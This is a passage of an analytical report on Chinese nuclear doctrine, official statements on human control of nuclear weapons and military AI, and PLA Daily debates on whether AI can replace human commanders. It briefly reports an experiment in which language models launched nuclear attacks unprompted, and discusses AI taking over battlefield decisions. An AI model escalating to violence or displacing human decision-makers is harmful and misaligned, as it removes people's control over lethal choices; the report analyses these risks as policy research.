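"The leadership" is also an imprecise term. In October 1969, during a border conflict with the Soviet Union, Mao's designated successor, Lin Biao, put the PLA on alert. His order apparently included the new missile force, the only known case of its kind. The 1967 regulations already kept nuclear orders at the top, but the episode raises the question of how many people at the top must agree.

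### What "automated command" meant

Cunningham's account of the manual includes an automated command system (p. 168). The system's history suggests that it was ordinary computerized command rather than an early form of AI. After 1973 the Central Military Commission and the General Staff chose the missile force to develop computerized command for the whole PLA. Its engineers first had to deal with unreliable computers and the difficulty of typing Chinese into them. In a test launch in October 1985, a microcomputer that could handle Chinese characters transmitted the commander's spoken instructions to the people carrying them out.

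By about 1998 every unit of the missile force had the system. According to Cunningham's summary of page 168, it transmits commands, combines intelligence from different sources and monitors launches as they happen. A commander in Beijing could watch live video of a distant crew preparing a missile, send the crew orders, and consult maps and weather reports. In 2014 the missile force's newspaper described brigade headquarters with four separate computer networks, including one used only for command and another for the internet.

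PLA reference books confirm that "automation" had a limited meaning: the system handled and displayed data, and people at each level gave the orders. A 2012 encyclopedia of the missile force gives "military command automation system" (*jundui zhihui zidonghua xitong*) and "military command information system" as two names for a network of people, equipment and software for command, communications and intelligence. It lists human-machine interaction among the system's characteristics. The PLA's official glossary defines the Second Artillery's version as a system through which each level of command directs the movements and missile use of the units below it.

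Software that combines intelligence is still decision support, but it can shape a decision by determining what the commander sees. The network, however, strengthened central control, because a headquarters that can see a launch crew and speak to it directly has less need to trust the officers in between. Mayer's guess that the party would want AI to speed up central decisions without delegating them therefore has a precedent in how the missile force used its first computers.

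The glossary dates from 2011 and the encyclopedia from 2012. They are good guides to what "automation" means in the manual, but they can't show how the PLA defines intelligentized command today.

### Nuclear threats during a conventional war

The manual's chapter on deterrence ends with the section that Kulacki translated, which many American experts have read as qualifying no first use. It describes a hypothetical war that China is losing to a nuclear-armed enemy with far better conventional weapons. The enemy is bombing China's most important targets, and China has no good way to stop it. On orders from the Supreme Command, the missile force would then "lower the nuclear coercion threshold", meaning it would threaten a nuclear attack to stop the conventional bombing.

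The section lists four situations that would justify this:

- conventional attacks that threaten nuclear power plants and could release radiation
- threats to large dams and other targets whose destruction would endanger great numbers of people
- threats of heavy or medium-scale bombing of the capital, other large cities, or political and economic centres
- a conventional war that keeps escalating and is going so badly that the country's survival is in danger

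China would first issue warnings through television, radio, print and the internet, then display its forces, and then hold launch exercises. It could also announce its intended targets, which the manual treats as the strongest form of nuclear coercion. Units must not improvise any of these steps, and the manual repeatedly instructs them to obey the Supreme Command.

Kulacki thinks the procedure is a bluff. Starting a nuclear war with the United States would bring catastrophic retaliation, and page 298, two pages after the section ends, restates the rule that China uses nuclear weapons only after a nuclear attack. He thinks the bluff might still work because American leaders doubt the no-first-use promise and couldn't be sure that China was bluffing. They might also fear that China would lose control of its weapons in the confusion, a danger that the economist Thomas Schelling called "the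 threat that leaves something to chance".

Two passages fit this reading less well. One tells units to make sure, if threats fail to stop the enemy, that the situation "after switching to nuclear attack" favours China. Read by itself, that describes first use. Kulacki rejects the first-use interpretation because the passage comes under an instruction to leave "room to maneuver", which he takes to mean a way to avoid carrying out the threat. The other passage calls for making sure "that our word can be believed, that we do as we say". This is odd advice for a bluff, although a bluff is more convincing if the crews who prepare the missiles don't know it is one.

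The section's title, which includes "Adjusting Nuclear Policy" in brackets, is also hard to square with a pure bluff. The public warnings are supposed to convince the enemy that the missile force has already made this adjustment. The most natural reading is that China would claim to have set its promise aside. The leadership would decide whether to actually do so, and a training manual can't settle that in advance. The section is therefore good evidence that the PLA in 2004 was preparing to make nuclear threats in a conventional war, but poor evidence that it was preparing to carry them out.

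The last instruction is to finish preparing for nuclear retaliation while the threats continue. Kulacki thinks this reflects a fear that the enemy might respond to the threats by striking first. The preparations would make that fear more reasonable, since warheads would be moving from their depot to the launch units. He reports that, because of this danger, many Chinese experts believe the leadership would never choose the option, even if the missile force trains for it.

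### Whether the 2013 edition dropped the idea

The manual's threats directly contradict the limits that the Academy's 2013 edition sets on deterrence. Kulacki's suggestion that China had narrowed its policy comes from a footnote to his 2015 report, where he added that the alert operations in the manual might no longer be part of China's nuclear strategy. He was careful about it, writing only that the passage "could mean" this. (The footnote dates the manual to 2003, but evidently refers to the same book.)

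There is a good case for his inference. The 2013 edition came after the Second Artillery's own manual and devotes a section to the force, so it was probably written with knowledge of what the manual contained. Its remark that the deterrent has no evident effect on non-nuclear military action also implies that the manual's threats wouldn't work.

The objection is that a strategy textbook doesn't cancel a service manual. To stop the missile force from practising a procedure, the PLA would have to issue an order or a new manual, and it would probably keep either one secret. The two texts could also have been in use together, since armed forces often prepare for things that their governments say they don't intend to do. The 2013 edition states the general policy, and the manual describes an emergency in which the leadership changes it.

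Chase found no major change in nuclear policy. This gives the objection some support, because abandoning a whole category of nuclear threat would have been a notable change. But the China Brief article doesn't discuss the manual's section on lowering the threshold, so Chase may not have had that section in mind.

The 2013 edition shows that strategists at the Academy had rejected nuclear threats against conventional attack, or at least no longer wanted to teach them. Missile units may have continued training to make them.

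### Doctrine since 2004

The Central Military Commission's outline for joint operations took effect on 7 November 2020, according to Global Times' *Joint PLA combat exercises to be normalized amid intensifying situation*, and Xinhua announced it six days later. *The PLA's New Joint Doctrine* (Finkelstein, 2021) called it the first update to the PLA's joint doctrine in 20 years. English-language sources often translate its title as "guidelines", so it can be confused with the military strategic guidelines, a different and higher-level document.

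The outline's text is secret, so outsiders have only official descriptions of it. A defence ministry spokesperson, quoted in PLA Daily's *China's guidelines on joint operations aim for future warfare* (2020), described it as the "top-level code of conduct" in the PLA's system of combat doctrine. Xinhua reported that it sets out basic concepts and responsibilities and deals with how to fight future wars. The commission issued it on a trial basis, so it can be changed after units have used it. None of these descriptions mentions nuclear weapons or a role for AI in command.

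The outline may have little to do with nuclear forces. According to CNA's summary of Finkelstein's report, the PLA wants to be able to carry out "integrated joint operations" in several domains, which mostly means getting the services to fight together under regional commanders. Conventional missile units can serve under those commanders, and some of their brigades are linked to the PLA's joint command network, but nuclear units take orders only from the Central Military Commission.

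The outline makes the 2004 manual weaker evidence of current doctrine. Finkelstein's subtitle describes the outline as the capstone of a new system of operations regulations, so more detailed rules presumably sit beneath it, perhaps including some for the Rocket Force. The manual belongs to the previous generation of doctrine, and the force it describes has since changed its name, its structure and many of its missiles. The same caution applies to *Science of Campaigns*, a National Defense University text translated by the China Aerospace Studies Institute. Almost all officers in the senior academies study it, but it also predates the outline.

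The rule of central control is the part of the manual most likely to still apply. It goes back to the regulations of 1967, well before China had a nuclear strategy in the usual sense, which *Making China's nuclear war plan* (Lewis and Xue, 2012) dates to the mid-1980s. The 2004 manual repeats the rule, the 2013 edition of the *Science of Military Strategy* requires it for nuclear use on any scale, and in 2019 Cunningham saw no sign that Chinese leaders were becoming less attached to it. The software is the part most likely to be out of date, because the Rocket Force has had more than twenty years to replace the programs that combined intelligence and passed it to commanders in 2004.

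## Party and state documents on nuclear weapons and military AI

White papers, party congress reports and five-year plans are the highest-ranking public sources. The government writes white papers largely for foreigners, and party leaders write congress reports and plans to set goals for officials, so these documents are of little use for predicting what a missile crew would do.

### Nuclear policy in the white papers

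China published its latest general defence white paper in July 2019. In a passage quoted in CGTN's *China never seeks hegemony, expansion or spheres of influence* (2019), it promised not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances". It also promised not to use or threaten to use them against countries that have none. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Chinese White Paper Subtly Criticizes Trump's Approach to Arms Control* found that the nuclear passages mostly repeated the 2015 white paper.

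In November 2025 China's State Council Information Office published *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, noted that it was the first of its kind since 2005. The white paper contains both promises in nearly the same words, and they appear again in *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), which the foreign ministry submitted in April 2026 to a conference of the treaty's members. The University's 2020 chapter on deterrence had omitted no first use, but these later documents make it very unlikely that this signalled a change of policy.

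The 2025 white paper restores a limit that the University's chapter lacked, stating that the nuclear force is meant to deter other countries from using or threatening to use nuclear weapons against China. This is close to the Academy's 2013 rule that the deterrent applies only to nuclear attacks and nuclear threats, but the limit now has the government's authority.

China has formally promised not to use nuclear weapons first against any country and not to threaten countries that have none, but neither promise rules out threatening a country that has them. The white paper adds that the weapons "are not intended to threaten other countries" and that China has never used them that way, which describes intentions and history and is not a further promise. The nuclear threats in the missile force's 2004 manual would therefore be in tension with the white paper without breaking either promise.

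The white paper commits China to keeping its nuclear force "lean and effective" and at "the minimum level required for national security". Beijing decides what its security requires, so this minimum is not necessarily stricter than the University's "reasonable and sufficient". The foreign ministry wrote in its April 2026 report that China had "continuously assessed challenges in the external security environment" while keeping to the minimum. Both documents criticise Golden Dome, the American missile-defence programme begun in January 2025. Under this wording, as under the University's, China could cite better interceptors to justify a larger force without changing its policy.

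Neither document gives the number of warheads or missiles. The white paper defends this by arguing that openness about intentions and policies matters more in present conditions. Rust thought readers hoping for detail about the arsenal would be disappointed, and that such detail was never likely.

The white paper is more definite about modernization. It reports that China is improving its early warning, command and control, rapid response, and ability to survive an attack and penetrate defences. The Academy had recommended most of this in 2013 as something China *should* do, so an argument in a textbook has become a government's account of what it is doing. (This doesn't mean that the textbook caused it. The authors may have known what was coming.)

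The state documents are less explicit than the 2013 edition about launching before enemy warheads explode. Neither the white paper nor the April 2026 report mentions the possibility. The closest passage is in the April report, where the ministry describes three stages. The nuclear forces normally keep "a moderate level of alert". If China comes under nuclear threat, the Central Military Commission orders a higher level. If China "suffers a nuclear attack", it strikes back.

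The ministry left unclear whether "suffers" rules out launch on warning, though a few more words would have settled it. In ordinary English a country suffers an attack when something hits it, which would rule out launch on warning. But anyone who shares the Academy strategists' view of when an attack begins could read "suffers" to include missiles still in flight.

"A moderate level of alert" also differs from the permanent high alert that the University's textbook prescribes for the Rocket Force. Some of the difference may be only apparent, because the textbook also covers units with conventional missiles, while the ministry was describing nuclear forces alone. The ministry also had a reason to sound relaxed, since it was reporting to other governments. Its higher rank makes its wording better evidence of declared policy, but not of what the crews do every day.

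### AI as a goal for the armed forces

The government was cautious about AI in its 2019 white paper, which said that war was evolving faster towards its informatized form and that intelligentized warfare was "on the horizon" (as translated in the Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the "New Era"*). The white paper also acknowledged that the PLA had not yet finished mechanizing. The University was equally cautious in 2020.

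Another sentence in the 2019 white paper lists AI, quantum information, big data, cloud computing and the Internet of Things as technologies that armed forces were applying more and more quickly. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organization, inferred that China meant to speed up its own use of them. That is a reasonable guess, but the sentence describes competition among all the major militaries and sets no task for the PLA.

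In one sentence of his report to the 20th party congress in October 2022, Xi called for a strong system of strategic deterrence, a larger share of forces for new domains, and faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. These are separate tasks, but the sentence is easy to misquote as a call for AI in the nuclear forces because it mentions deterrence and AI so close together. The PLA also uses the term "strategic deterrence" for more than nuclear deterrence.

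The Central Committee followed the same pattern in October 2025, in its recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan. It called for stronger strategic deterrence forces, which it justified as protecting global strategic balance and stability. Separately, it called for unmanned and intelligent forces and the means to counter an opponent's. It also wanted the PLA to make better use of data and build an intelligentized military system. That last aim is broader than anything in the 2020 textbook, which focused mostly on intelligentized equipment, and it could be read broadly enough to include command. But a goal for the whole armed forces doesn't show whether the nuclear forces are an exception.

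In July 2026 Xi called for wider military use of unmanned systems and AI. Because he chairs the Central Military Commission, his call carries more weight with officers than a textbook does, and it will affect what they buy and practise with. It continues the 2022 emphasis on pairing AI with unmanned systems, but a general call of this kind is not permission to automate a nuclear launch.

The November 2025 white paper is the one document here that spends several paragraphs on restraint in military AI. It mentions drone swarms, intelligent weapon platforms and AI-assisted systems in recent wars. It then sets out conditions: people must bear the final responsibility, "all relevant weapons systems" must be under human control, and military AI must comply with international humanitarian law. It also calls for quality control and a way to respond when something goes wrong. The military newspaper's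 position on commanders is similar. The University's 2020 section on military AI has no such rule on human control.

The official English text seems to repeat a mistake from the machine translation of the 2020 edition. It states that China "advances its military intelligence", but the passage is about AI, so "intelligence" almost certainly means "intelligentization".

### What Xi and Biden agreed in Lima

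Xi and President Joe Biden met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also called for weighing the risks of military AI and developing it "in a prudent and responsible manner".

Beijing issued two accounts the next morning. The first, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), has the clause on nuclear weapons but not the sentence on military AI. The second, a foreign ministry spokesperson's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), followed about three and a half hours later and has both, so the evidence for China's commitment doesn't rest on an American paraphrase. Apart from the opening verb, the words on human control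 are identical in all three English texts, which suggests that officials agreed on them in advance.

The clause covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It appears in a paragraph about AI but doesn't mention AI, so it would apply equally to an automatic trigger that doesn't use AI. It doesn't cover the steps before the decision, such as detecting missiles, judging whether the warning is real, choosing targets and drawing up options. It also doesn't cover transmitting the order to the crews or carrying it out.

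Suppose software shows China's leaders a 97 percent probability that an attack is under way and lists three responses. The leaders have ten minutes and choose the first. This would comply with the Lima wording because a person made the decision, even though software did most of the analysis behind it. The clause also doesn't specify how many people must agree, how senior they must be, or how much time they need to have real control.

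The United States, Britain and France went further in 2022 than the later Lima wording. They promised to keep human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The Lima wording omits both "informing", which covers warning and advice, and "executing", which extends to the launch.

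China had turned down the longer version two months before Lima, when it declined to sign the document from a September 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul. China has shunned the declarations from this series of summits, according to SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute. The refusal doesn't show which part of the Seoul document China objected to, because the document dealt with many other subjects and China generally prefers to discuss such rules at the United Nations. Beijing may also have wanted to remain free to use AI in warning and decision support.

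The Lima statement has no legal force. The two governments didn't sign a treaty or even a joint text, they defined no terms, and neither can inspect the other's command system. In *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan (2024), described it as a basic principle to build on and the first statement of its kind by the two countries. He didn't think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. He answered "No, obviously not" when asked whether he had any assurance that Donald Trump, then president-elect, would carry the agreement forward.

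### Whether Beijing has repeated it

Beijing appears to have come closest to a commitment to keep nuclear decisions in human hands in paragraph 33 of the foreign ministry's April 2026 report, which recalls that Xi and Biden affirmed the need for human control in November 2024. This matters because China chose to repeat the wording to the members of a treaty seventeen months later, when Biden was out of office and nobody was obliging it to. But the ministry only reports what the two presidents affirmed and doesn't say that China *will* keep nuclear decisions in human hands.

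The ministry describes China's own nuclear policy and command in paragraphs 5 to 14. The sentence on human control comes much later, under transparency and confidence-building, among joint statements with Russia and the United States. This placement makes it look more like part of a diplomatic record than a rule of Chinese nuclear doctrine.

The white paper of November 2025 was an obvious place to require human control of nuclear use, but neither its nuclear section nor its AI section mentions it. The nuclear section describes highly centralized command and units that carry out the commission's orders exactly, and the AI section requires human control of "relevant weapons systems". Readers can infer the rule from the two sections, since a nuclear missile is surely a weapons system and the commission consists of people. However, the paper doesn't define "relevant", a warning network isn't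 a weapon, and a strict chain of command below the commission doesn't limit what information software may provide to its members before they give the order.

Other nuclear powers have made more direct statements about human control of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's comparison, last reviewed in July 2026, quotes the American report to the same conference as promising to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases for informing and executing the president's decisions. Russia reported that human judgement plays a decisive role, and an Indian official said in February 2026 that nuclear decisions "will remain under human control". For China, the comparison includes only the Lima statement and the white paper's general sentence on weapons.

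On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which deals with AI in nuclear command, control and communications. According to the United Nations summary, the Assembly demanded that states maintain "human control and oversight". The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* lists China among those abstaining. The other four nuclear powers that the non-proliferation treaty recognizes, the United States, Russia, Britain and France, all voted against.

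Then, on 30 April 2026, the foreign ministry listed what China wanted in the treaty conference's final document. The *Working Paper on the Elements of the Final Document* (2026) has 25 points, including a call for a treaty or political statement on mutual no first use, but doesn't mention AI or human control. When China can choose the subject, it talks about no first use because it can criticize the other nuclear powers for not making the same promise.

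China's talks with the Trump administration have advanced the discussion of AI but shifted it away from nuclear weapons. After the May 2026 summit in Beijing, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a protocol to keep AI models from non-state groups, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Wraps China Visit*. In September the two presidents met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The two governments could eventually use a standing channel to settle what "human control" means, which they can't do in a summit statement.

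Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November 2026. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026) reports Bessent's account of 20 November, in which he said humans "should always be involved" in military decisions made by "SI", for super intelligence, the administration's name for AI. This wording is broader than Lima's because it covers all military decisions, but weaker because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. It comes from an American cabinet member's interview, so it shouldn't be quoted as a Chinese commitment. A week later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

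| Statement | What it asks of people | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | Control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions | None |
| Lima, November 2024 | Control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Affirmed with the US; recalled in April 2026 |
| Arms-control white paper, November 2025 | Control of "all relevant weapons systems" | Its own statement |
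| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI | Abstained |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Involvement in all military decisions made by AI | Agreed, by Bessent's account |

### How much declared policy is worth

The obvious objection to all these documents is that a promise is easy to publish, outsiders can't check it, and leaders who believed the country was about to be destroyed could quickly drop it. The missile force's 2004 manual includes a procedure for telling an enemy that China has adjusted its nuclear policy. Human control is an even easier promise to make, because a party leadership that guards its command of the army as closely as China's does would not be eager to let a computer start a nuclear war.

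In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026), the director of the Arms Control Association, makes a similar complaint about every nuclear power. He considers the "human in the loop" principle necessary but insufficient and calls national policies that governments can change "inadequate". He notes that the United States included human control of nuclear weapons in the first draft of its 2023 declaration on military AI but left it out of the published version. He would prefer concrete measures, such as keeping early-warning AI physically disconnected from the authority to launch. No Chinese document described here contains a commitment that specific.

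The vote on resolution 80/23 also supports the objection. Four governments that had affirmed human control in their own words voted against a text urging them to publish policies for implementing it. They may have had good reasons, but states evidently find it easier to accept the principle than the details.

Foreigners may doubt China's declared nuclear policy, but PLA authors have to write within it. An officer can't argue in a textbook that China should use nuclear weapons first, because the party has settled the question and reviewers would remove the passage. The best evidence for this is in texts that come close to contradicting the no-first-use pledge. The classified 2004 manual still reminds missile crews of the pledge, and writers at the Academy defended launch on warning as compatible with it.

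The Academy's argument also shows how declared policy can fail to constrain what subordinate texts say openly. The Academy kept the wording of the promise but changed its meaning. Vaguer promises leave more room for this, and "human control over the decision" is very vague. A PLA theorist could recommend AI for warning, for advice and for choosing targets, and truthfully claim to be following Xi's words in Lima.

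The reply is stronger for no first use than for human control. Beijing has repeated no first use since 1964, built its diplomacy around it and asked other nuclear powers to sign a treaty on it, so abandoning it would cause embarrassment abroad and confusion at home. The human-control sentence is two years old, and its clearest Chinese versions describe something Xi affirmed jointly with an American president. It probably stops PLA writers from openly proposing that a machine decide on a launch, but this is hard to test because the 2013 and 2020 textbooks, which predate the sentence, contain no such proposal either.

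## The military newspaper on AI and the human commander

Years before Xi and Biden made their statement on nuclear weapons, PLA Daily was publishing articles telling officers that a machine must not replace the commander. The newspaper, which dates from 1956, belongs to the Central Military Commission, and most of its readers are serving soldiers. It is therefore a good source for what the commission wants, or at least allows, those soldiers to hear about AI, and it goes into much more detail than a white paper.

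Most of the detail comes from signed articles on military theory. The newspaper typically prints four of them every Tuesday and Thursday, according to *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* by a Japanese army colonel (Takagi 2025). Editors check that the articles fit party and military positions, but the writers don't have to agree with one another. The theory page has a heading called 观点争鸣, or "contending viewpoints".

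A signed article represents only its author's view, but if many writers make the same point for years, and officials make it too, it is fair to call it the institution's position. Analysts of Chinese politics interpret repetition the same way on other subjects. The Jamestown Foundation judged one PLA Daily series important partly because it ran to at least 26 articles over more than six weeks.

On 11 March 2026 the defence ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, warned against giving AI too much influence over decisions in war and letting algorithms decide who lives and dies. PLA Daily published his remarks. Jiang was answering a question about American operations against Venezuela and Iran, so the warning was also a criticism of the United States. The English headline included a call for "human primacy". Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, had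 noted that this term was new in the English version of the November 2025 white paper.

### Counting the articles

Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, measured how often the message appears. Jaehwan Lim, who teaches international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University in Japan, collected more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026. Lim used Chinese keywords to select about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or party control, then searched their full text for combinations of keywords and nearby phrases. An article counted as asserting the commander's final authority if it explicitly gave the last decision, or responsibility for it, to a human commander rather than a machine. The articles were not classified by hand or by an automated classifier.

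| PLA Daily articles | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6-fold |
| Asserting the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4-fold |
| The assertion as a share of all AI articles | 4.7% | 6.1% | 1.3-fold |
| Linking AI to the quality of data | 9 | 77 | 8.6-fold |

Over seven years, the number of articles asserting the commander's authority grew by about 19 percent a year, while AI coverage as a whole grew by about 15 percent. These figures support Lim's main point that growing enthusiasm for AI did not displace this message.

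They don't show that writers have become more insistent. The assertion belongs mainly in articles about AI *and command*, and Lim reports that these "roughly tripled" over the same period. A 3.4-fold rise is also roughly a tripling, so the assertion may simply have kept pace with its subject. Even the rise from 4.7 to 6.1 percent of all AI articles is modest. If the yearly counts vary by chance in the usual way, a gap that large would turn up about one time in ten with no underlying change. (The other 94 percent of AI articles in 2025 are no evidence of disagreement, since someone writing about drone maintenance has no reason to bring up command authority.)

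A keyword search also doesn't show who holds a view. The phrase "human-in-the-loop", one of Lim's examples, might appear in a description of American policy or in a prediction that people will eventually leave the loop. Lim is careful to present the figures as a measure of how often the newspaper frames the issue in a certain way.

Some articles lean the other way, though Lim does not say how many. Takagi reviewed all the roughly 370 theory articles from 2023, of which 132 dealt with military AI and 40 discussed its use in decision-making. Some writers expected AI to develop in three phases. It would first help commanders, for example by finding similar wars in history, and then draft whole operational plans. In the last phase, it would run through the entire process from planning to combat and dominate decisions on the battlefield. These articles show that the paper's editors will print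 the idea, at least as a forecast rather than a proposal for the present.

### Why a person has to decide

In these articles, machines usually process information, draft options and screen them, and a person chooses. Two different arguments support this division of labour.

One argument is about ability. The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025) describes a PLA Daily article from New Year's Eve 2024, which argued that human commanders can react to events and exploit an enemy's weaknesses, while AI stays within the limits of its algorithms and often lacks originality. This argument gets weaker as the models improve. Takagi found that some PLA Daily writers already doubted it in 2023. They pointed out that AI had outscored 90 percent of American bar exam takers, and thought AI had a good chance of surpassing most commanders.

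The other argument, which Lim paraphrases from a 2025 article, is that AI cannot settle who holds command authority because only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. Better software doesn't change this, since even a program that plans better than any general can't stand trial.

But the argument from responsibility does not by itself justify close human control. A commander can give an autonomous weapon a great deal of freedom, even leaving it to run unsupervised overnight, and still be responsible for what it does.

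Li Shihua, Zhang Zhichang and Cao Xinhu wrote in PLA Daily in May 2021 that machine-learning systems have blind spots that people can't predict, and that the risk rises with the machine's autonomy. That is a good reason to keep a person in charge. But they also called decisions based only on commanders' experience dull and slow. They estimated that the cycle of observing, deciding and acting took about three days in the 1991 Gulf War, ten minutes in Iraq in 2003, and almost no time for the drones over Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020. Those estimates are a good reason to think the person won't keep up, and the writers didn't resolve the conflict.

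Hu Jianwen and Wang Keqiang made a more practical proposal in PLA Daily in May 2020, though only for wargames. They thought computerized wargames had become less useful as the program did more and people intervened less. They would have the computer handle routine matters such as movement and energy consumption, and have people make the command decisions.

Researchers at the National Defense University have tried putting an AI in the human commander's place, according to Chen, a South China Morning Post reporter. Their "AI commander," in a laboratory of the university's Joint Operations College, holds supreme command in large simulated wars. Chen writes that China forbids AI to lead its armed forces and that the program is confined to the laboratory. The principle of human command evidently limits where the PLA uses such a system but doesn't stop the PLA from testing how well it performs.

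### From approving each action to supervising a system

PLA Daily articles use three terms that are also common in English. With a human *in the loop*, the machine waits for a person to approve each action. With a human *on the loop*, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human *out of the loop*, it acts without supervision once someone has started it. According to Lim, the articles describe commanders who delegate limited autonomy but keep the authority to intervene.

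That position allows supervision as well as approval, as does the paper on military AI that China submitted to the United Nations in 2021. The paper called for human control of "relevant weapon systems" and, as Saalman notes, for efforts to ensure that people can suspend them at any time. A supervisor needs that power, but it is of little use if the system finishes acting before the supervisor understands what it is doing.

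Some writers want to give machines more freedom, at least in small tactical units. A 2023 PLA Daily article on mixed formations recommends that uncrewed vehicles hold their place in the formation, avoid threats automatically and carry out orders from crewed vehicles with relative autonomy. It treats their present dependence on human controllers as a weakness. A person would still set the task and its limits but would no longer approve each move.

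Li, Zhang and Cao also sort intelligent weapons by how detailed a person's instructions must be. The simplest follow fixed rules, more advanced ones work from the commander's intent, and the most advanced regulate their own actions within a general operational concept. A commander could claim to have made the decision in all three cases, though in the last case that decision might be a few sentences long.

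The New Year's Eve article favoured another arrangement, in which "humans plan and AI executes", according to DT Next, an Indian news outlet. In the usual order, AI drafts options and a commander picks one, so the person acts last and can catch the machine's mistakes. Reversing that order may be sensible for a swarm of drones, but it would be alarming in a missile force, where a launch can't be called back.

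### Whether the principle covers nuclear weapons

These articles contain no rule for nuclear command. The writers set out the principle for command in general, and their examples are drones, infantry, firepower and joint operations. Lim's study has no separate count for nuclear forces.

Two articles come close to the subject. In 2020, on the same page as Hu and Wang's article, Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei warned that human supervision might weaken greatly, or disappear, at every level from tactics to strategic decisions. They imagined a fully automated battlefield on which AI quickly picks out targets "from missile silos to aircraft carriers" and designs the strikes. Opponents would have less time to respond and more reason to attack first, so strategic stability would be at great risk, and a misjudgement by an automated system could be devastating. The mentions of silos and strategic stability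 clearly suggest nuclear war, but Xu and Yang wrote about using AI to attack missiles and didn't discuss who or what would order a missile launch.

*Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025) does mention nuclear weapons. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng work at the National Defense University, and Hu designed the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. They ask whether artificial general intelligence could become an "ultimate deterrent", as nuclear weapons have. They argue that it will deter much less unless people give it the authority to fire, but that giving it this authority means machines will decide whether people live or die. They then mention an experiment in which language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks even though the researchers had assigned them a neutral posture. (They credit it to Cornell University, but researchers at Stanford, Georgia Tech and two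 other institutions did the work.) Rong and Hu conclude that AI must remain under human control. They use the experiment as a warning about AI in general and never apply their conclusion to China's own nuclear forces.

It is reasonable to infer that a military that won't let software replace a battlefield commander won't let it start a nuclear war. The inference is weaker for the steps before a launch order, which the Lima wording also leaves out, because the newspaper treats processing sensor data and drafting options as suitable work for machines. The Jamestown Foundation reports that Chinese specialists debate AI in nuclear early warning, but they do so in other publications.

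The word "commander" also fits nuclear decisions badly. In the manuals and textbooks, the top leadership decides on nuclear use and missile commanders carry out the decision. Even in non-nuclear matters, a PLA commander often doesn't decide alone. According to T2COM (2025), a US Army command, the unit's party committee votes on major decisions, with the political officer as secretary and the commander as deputy secretary, although the rules allow independent decisions in an emergency.

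Lim found that PLA Daily writers defend human command on operational grounds well over twenty times as often as on grounds of party control, although Lim adds that the two overlap in the PLA. The party's determination to keep nuclear weapons under its control is probably a stronger barrier to an automatic launch than any argument in the newspaper, but it gives the party no reason to keep AI out of its leaders' briefings.

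### Purges and the promise

Lim thinks Xi is undermining the promise. The investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli in January 2026 removed the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. When Lim wrote in August, only two of the Central Military Commission's seven members were left, Xi and Zhang Shengmin, whose career had been in discipline inspection. Nobody had replaced Liu as head of the Joint Staff Department, which plans operations. Three American researchers had shown in *Foreign Affairs*, from thousands of procurement requests, that the PLA was buying AI for targeting, undersea tracking and decision support. They suggested that China's leaders might want such systems to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. Lim goes further and sees both the purges and the turn to AI as signs that Xi doesn't trust the army to fight well.

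The vacancies and the purchases are well documented, but the link between them is mostly inference. According to *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026), official explanations of the January removals cite corruption and damage to the system that gives the commission's chairman the final say. Lim concedes that the real reasons are uncertain. The PLA's interest in AI also predates the removals, as PLA Daily printed 967 articles on the subject in 2018. The war in Iran provides a simpler motive for hurrying now. Liu reports in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military* that a PLA Daily commentary urged faster adoption after American and Israeli forces used AI against Iran. The PLA would probably have drawn the same lesson even with a full set of trusted generals.

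Lim also contrasts the newspaper with the leadership, and suggests that if AI is replacing weakened commanders, someone is imposing this on the institution against its stated view. This is hard to accept as it stands, because the newspaper belongs to the commission that Xi chairs, and the government's white paper and the ministry's spokesman state the same principle as the newspaper. The principle looks more like Xi's declared policy than the officer corps' resistance to it.

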